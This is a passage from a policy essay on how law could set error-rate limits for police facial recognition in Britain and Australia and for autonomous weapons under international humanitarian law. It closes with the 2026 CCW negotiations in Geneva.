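The national database is a harder case. Home Office tests in 2022 showed more false positives for women, and independent testing followed. Police chiefs acted on the result for one month, then went back to the old setting. The equality duty prompted scrutiny, but it did not set a maximum acceptable gap in false positives between women and men or prevent the chiefs from reversing the change.

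### Limits on false alerts

The College of Policing advises that the false alert rate for live systems should be 0.1% or less in most situations. The Home Office adopted a similar limit, below 1 in 1,000, for finding people who are subject to deportation orders as they pass through ports (Biometric Update, *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with PoC at ports*). The rules for immigration enforcement also include accuracy thresholds (McConvey, October 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*).

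The first port trial, at Holyhead in Wales in November 2025, met the limit. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports about 7,500 faces, two interventions and no false alerts. By the rule of three, the false alert rate was below about 0.04% with 95% confidence, assuming each face belonged to a different person.

But a 0.1% limit on the false alert rate is far too loose for such rare targets. At that rate, Holyhead could have had seven or eight false alerts alongside its two interventions, and Western Australia could have had 1,381 alongside its 283 correct alerts, a PPV of 17%. For half of Western Australia's alerts to be correct, the rate can be at most 0.02%, and for nine in ten to be correct, it can be at most 0.0023%. The trial would meet both limits, since the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 0.0011%.

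The limit also applies to the average across the whole crowd, so software that wrongly flagged 4% of a group making up 2% of the crowd would still pass if it made no other false matches.

### Matches treated as evidence

In 2025 the Home Office defended the database by saying that a trained user and an investigating officer review every match, and that police must treat a match as intelligence to follow up, never as evidence. It asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to check. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Guardian's account of the inspectors' November 2026 report, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR is retrospective facial recognition). Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the results.

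So the safeguard meant to make up for the software's bias was itself unreliable, and nobody had measured by how much. According to police chiefs' documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but it is not known how many people officers have questioned because of a false match. After a live alert, officers in London held Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, for what he says was 30 minutes while he proved that he wasn't the man on their list.

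The inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Each wrongly kept photograph lengthens the list and adds another chance that an innocent person will come up as a suspect.

### Should the law set a number?

The government plans a law on police face recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises an independent body with powers to enforce standards, and the accompanying announcement promises independent tests for bias. Neither commits the government to an error limit. Some critics want more than a limit. Gikay (2026), a legal scholar, notes that common proposals include a ban on use in public places or a moratorium.

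The month-long threshold change is the best argument for a legal cap on each group's false positive rate. Police chiefs had evidence of bias and a setting that reduced it, but they gave up that setting because it was inconvenient. They could not have done so under a cap of 1%, which would have ruled out thresholds of 0.80 and even 0.85, where the rate for Black women was 1.2%. Of the five thresholds in the table, only 0.90 would have passed, and at that setting the software misses 8% of all the people it should find and 17% of the Black men. Parliament would have to accept those misses openly, which is better than letting police chiefs decide in private.

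The main objection is that laboratory results don't show how accurate the software is in police use. The laboratory's pictures were sharp and well framed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police submit stills from security cameras and doorbells. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality, so a threshold may need adjusting for each use. Western Australia's police cite the British tests and those of NIST, the American standards institute, as evidence that their software is accurate, but tests on British volunteers don't provide an error rate for Aboriginal Australians. The College of Policing treats NIST's tests as a starting point and advises forces to measure their own systems on realistic data.

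Good field results aren't enough to certify a system either. Essex Police had one wrong alert in 61 and later paused their live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

A legal limit can also apply to field results, but this works only for the overall rate of false alerts, not for the rate in each group. Police check each live alert anyway, so counting the wrong ones takes little extra work, and an outside auditor could verify the count. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *WA police facial recognition* complains that audited figures of this kind are scarce. For groups, the numbers are too small. If a group made up 4% of the faces in the Western Australian trial, the expected number of false alerts for that group would be 0.4 over the whole trial, and fewer than four even at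 ten times the average rate. The police also delete every face that raises no alert. That protects privacy, but a group's rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of its members walked past.

Groups therefore have to be compared in a controlled test, and the objection is about the pictures used in it. A tester could film volunteers from each group with the cameras police use, in the street and at night, then search those frames against a list as large as the real one. Long lists help because they produce enough false matches to measure. The law could cap each group's false-match rate in that test, measured at the threshold the force uses, and set a minimum PPV for alerts in the field.

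## Weapons and the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants

Police who stop someone because of a false match can let the person go, but a weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter may kill at once. The law that forbids such killing doesn't specify an error rate that a laboratory could test against.

### What the law requires

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Article 51 prohibits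 an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality.

Article 36 is the protocol's closest equivalent to certification. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapon and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding and reviews its weapons under its own rules.

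None of these articles sets a numerical limit on doubt, and lawyers disagree about how much is too much. If any doubt ruled out an attack, attacks would almost never be allowed. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only where "substantial doubt" remains. When the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the siege of Sarajevo, it asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the person was a combatant.

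### Three ways to set a limit

Suppose the example system now looks for fighters in drone images. It flags 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians, and a weapon attacks everyone it flags. The drone flies over three places with 10,000 people in each. Fighters make up 90% of the people at the front line, 20% in a half-empty town, and 1% in a city.

A drafter could require a minimum certainty for each attack, cap the harm to civilians, or require the weapon to do as well as a reasonable soldier. The soldiers in the last row, who are also invented, wrongly attack 5% of civilians at the front, 2% in the town and 0.2% in the city. Soldiers at the front are quickest to fire because they expect to see fighters there.

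| | Front line | Town | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters attacked | 8,100 | 1,800 | 90 |
| Civilians attacked | 10 | 80 | 99 |
| At least 95% of those attacked are fighters | 99.9%, pass | 95.7%, pass | 48%, fail |
| At most 2% of civilians attacked | 1%, pass | 1%, pass | 1%, pass |
| At most 50 civilians attacked | 10, pass | 80, fail | 99, fail |
| Fewer civilians attacked than soldiers would attack | 10 against 50, pass | 80 against 160, pass | 99 against 20, fail |

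The system passes all four tests at the front but fails three of them in the city. An Article 36 reviewer would therefore have trouble calling it unlawful everywhere, and would more likely approve it for use only in some places.

Requiring a minimum certainty comes closest to the rule on doubt, but whether a weapon meets it depends on the share of people present who are fighters, which nobody in a war knows precisely. At the limits in the sample certificate (12% misses and 1.2% false alarms), the weapon reaches 95% certainty only where at least 21% of the people are fighters, so it falls just short even in the town. If half the town's fighters slipped away overnight, the share of attacks that hit fighters would drop from 95.7% to about 92%, and the operators might not notice. A fixed certainty also doesn't limit the total harm. At 95%, a thousand attacks would hit about 50 civilians, and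 ten thousand would hit about 500.

The 2% cap on the error rate for civilians protects them very little in a populated place. In a city of a million people where one in a hundred is a fighter, a system that mistook 1% of civilians for fighters would attack 9,900 civilians and still pass.

Comparing the system with a soldier fits the Galić judgment best. However, the "reasonable" soldier is a legal ideal that the average soldier may not meet. A tester would also need to know how often soldiers misjudge people in the same conditions, which is as hard to measure as the machine's error rate. Even if machines and soldiers make errors at the same average rate, machines can do more harm at once, because every copy of a program makes the same mistake. If the program confuses irrigation pipes with rocket launchers, the whole fleet could attack farmers in the same week.

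All of these tests rightly leave out the fighters that the weapon misses, because the law doesn't oblige anyone to attack every fighter. The cost rule used earlier to choose thresholds does count them, so a commander who thought letting a fighter go was four times as bad as killing a civilian would attack anyone with at least a 20% chance of being a fighter. The presumption of civilian status forbids this, so the limit on civilian harm has to come first.

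On the bell-curve model, the example system could reach 95% certainty in the city with a stricter threshold, but it would then catch only about 57% of fighters while flagging 0.03% of civilians. To show a false positive rate that low, a laboratory would need to test about 10,000 civilians without wrongly flagging any. The test would have to include the civilians who look most like fighters, such as hunters, armed guards and men digging ditches. If look-alikes made up a quarter of the civilians and the system wrongly flagged 10.5% of them at its installed setting, as in the earlier example, its overall false positive rate would be 3%, and 23% of its flags in the city would be right.

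### What a test can't label

Those calculations assume that a tester can say who is a fighter. A soldier in uniform usually counts as one by status, but a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A man with a rifle may be on his way to an ambush or guarding his sheep, and the difference may lie in what he intends. If 60 of 100 armed men on a road are fighters, and the other 40 look and move exactly like them, no camera-based system can exceed 60% accuracy on that group, however much training data it has.

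Lawyers who know exactly what a person does can still disagree about whether that person is a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role under the Geneva Conventions, argued in guidance from 2009 that members of an armed group can be targeted because of their status only if their continuous function is to fight. Under that test, a recruiter or financier remains a civilian. The United States takes the wider view that belonging to a hostile armed group can be enough. Suppose 30% of the group members the system flags in the town have no fighting role. About 96% of its flags are then right under the American definition, and 67% under the ICRC's. Whoever certifies the system would have to choose a definition before measuring its error rate.

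Fighters can also suddenly stop being lawful targets. Article 41 protects anyone who clearly intends to surrender or whom wounds have put out of action, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. If 2% of the fighters flagged at the front line are in that position and the system can't recognize them, it attacks 162 protected people, sixteen times as many as the ten civilians. The front line looked like the safest place to use the weapon only because the test counted these people as correct hits.

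To show with 95% confidence that a system attacks at most 1% of people who are surrendering, a laboratory would need to test it on 299 independent surrenders without a mistake. Actors could stage the surrenders, but a frightened or badly wounded person may behave differently. Someone crawling away from an explosion may be injured or taking cover, and the image may not show which.

Field results are also hard to label. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that American officials counted all men of military age killed in a drone strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence proved otherwise. Under that rule, nearly every strike on men counts as a success. After most strikes, no independent investigator reaches the site to check who was killed, and nobody checks whether the people the system didn't flag were combatants.

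Proportionality is a separate problem from identifying the target, because a missile aimed at a correctly identified fighter may still kill the family next door. Software can estimate how many bystanders an explosion would hurt, and testers can compare the estimate with real blasts. But whether that harm is excessive depends on what the commander expects to gain, which may change during the battle. A test could measure how often a system's judgments match those of a panel of officers, though where reasonable officers disagree, a high score would only show that the system's judgments match the majority's.

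### Tanks, radars and missiles

Most of these difficulties shrink when the target is a military object. Whether a vehicle is a tank doesn't depend on what its driver intends, so testers can park tanks among tractors and lorries and know the right answer for each. The FAA did much the same with bombs and suitcases.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on, it attacks when sensor readings fit a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. Mines are a crude example. According to the paper, armed forces today generally use such weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians, or behind barriers that keep civilians out, and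 a person who can intervene supervises almost all of them.

In law, such things are military objectives "by nature". Other objects become targets only through their use. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian service before the strike. The bus would look the same in both uses, so a test of image recognition would miss the error of striking it after its return.

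Restricting a weapon to tanks doesn't remove the base rate problem. Suppose the weapon attacks none of 3,000 civilian vehicles in a laboratory test. Its false positive rate is then below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the rate were 0.1% and the weapon attacked 90% of tanks, fewer than half of the vehicles it attacked would be tanks on a motorway where one vehicle in a thousand is a tank. In a desert where half the vehicles are tanks, 99.9% of those it attacked would be tanks. A commander also has to consider who is near the tank and whether its crew has surrendered.

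An enemy will try to make the test results useless with decoys, disguises and jamming. The ICRC's 2025 paper argues that such deception, along with hacking and unexpected interactions with other weapons, makes autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Certifying that a system can recognise tanks is feasible, but the system would therefore need frequent retesting against the enemy's new tactics.

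### Is testing enough?

In a working paper addressed to governments, the ICRC (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people wouldn't carry a significant risk of breaking the law, including the rule against refusing to take prisoners. It also warns that armed groups could misuse such weapons and that police could acquire them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

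Campaigners share these aims and are wary of tests as a safeguard. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, cautions against relying on "realistic simulations" for testing. This caution is justified because simulated civilians behave as their programmers expected.

Governments and lawyers who favour testing reply that a weapon's lawfulness depends on where and how people use it. The American lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that even a system unable to tell civilians from fighters could be lawful to use against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes. The table of three places supports their point, because the same machine was right 48% of the time in the city and 99.9% at the front.

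American policy is similar. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons that target people. Developers must test a system in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and the system needs new tests if machine learning changes its software. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from an operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions that include some supervised defences for bases and ships.

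This is a serious procedure, and limits on time and area are appropriate conditions because they help control who is present. But the directive sets no maximum error rate for civilians. Its reviewers belong to the department that wants the weapon, and the public can't see most of the results. Without a limit set in advance, the reviewers could approve the example system for the town, the city or neither and still comply with the directive.

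The ICRC has the stronger case on weapons that target people, mainly because some of those people may be surrendering or wounded. Clearing civilians from an area is the strongest answer to the base rate problem, but it doesn't protect fighters who are surrendering or wounded. A sentry gun behind a fence could pause and call an operator whenever a person stops moving or raises their hands, but the operator would then decide the hard cases, which amounts to conceding that the machine can't. For weapons that target tanks and missiles, the supporters of testing have the stronger case.

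Armies also use software that proposes targets for people to approve. These tools fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, so a treaty based on that definition wouldn't cover them. Wolf (2025) applies the duty of precaution to each stage of AI-supported targeting. The main advantage of this approach is that checking can make a weak flag more reliable. In the city, where 48% of the system's flags are right, a second source of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21 would raise the figure to 95%, provided its errors were independent of the first source's. An intercepted phone call might meet that condition, but an analyst's review of the same video usually doesn't.

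Checking one stage of an attack doesn't rule out errors at the next. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that a man in a house is a fighter, and there is a one-in-ten chance that he leaves before the missile arrives. The chance that the missile finds a fighter there is then about 86%, and a certificate for the recognition software wouldn't account for the drop. An army could measure how often each stage catches planted errors and how old its information is when it fires. Those measurements would provide evidence about the whole procedure, but they wouldn't settle disagreements over who counts as a fighter.

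### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts wrote a set of elements for a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

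The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's working draft, called for testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations" of use in operational environments. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that critics at an online consultation in January 2026 objected that the draft merely recommended legal reviews, testing and training. Stop Killer Robots asked for deleted wording on predictability and reliability to be restored.

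According to the ICRC's working paper, by July the draft had both provisions for tests in realistic and variable environments and a requirement that the functions that identify, select and attack targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". Like "appropriate" accuracy in the EU's AI Act, "adequately" doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. Still, the ICRC considered the wording essential, because commanders can't control a weapon whose behaviour they can't predict.

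A machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presenting a revised draft on 3 September. He acknowledged that some states didn't accept certain terms in one paragraph as agreed law, and said he had added text to clarify them. He also weakened a duty to ensure that people understand the weapon, so that it required only ensuring that they can understand it.

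EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch summarised it a few days later at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's whole life, and a requirement that its use and expected effects "can be understood", but did not mention testing or reliability by name. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

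That decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November 2026. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed negotiations on a "draft protocol" to finish by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons, and its delegate had said in September that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

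The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a supporter of a treaty, describes how negotiators cut back the text overnight, replacing "protocol" with "instrument". At about two in the morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later both had been removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

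The conference rejected a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and instead gave the expert group a mandate to draft a text in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that states will decide only after the drafting whether the text should be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel among the opponents who weakened the agreement. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the drafting mandate a significant step forward in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

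The agreed phrase sets no requirement for testing or reliability, so any such rule will have to come from the drafting. The experts are unlikely to agree on a maximum error rate for attacks on civilians, and a single figure would hide how error rates differ between a front line and a city. They could still require each state to record, before it uses a weapon, how often the weapon wrongly selected civilians and surrendering fighters in tests, which definition of a fighter the testers used, and where the results apply. Even without a treaty, a state could add those records to its Article 36 reviews.
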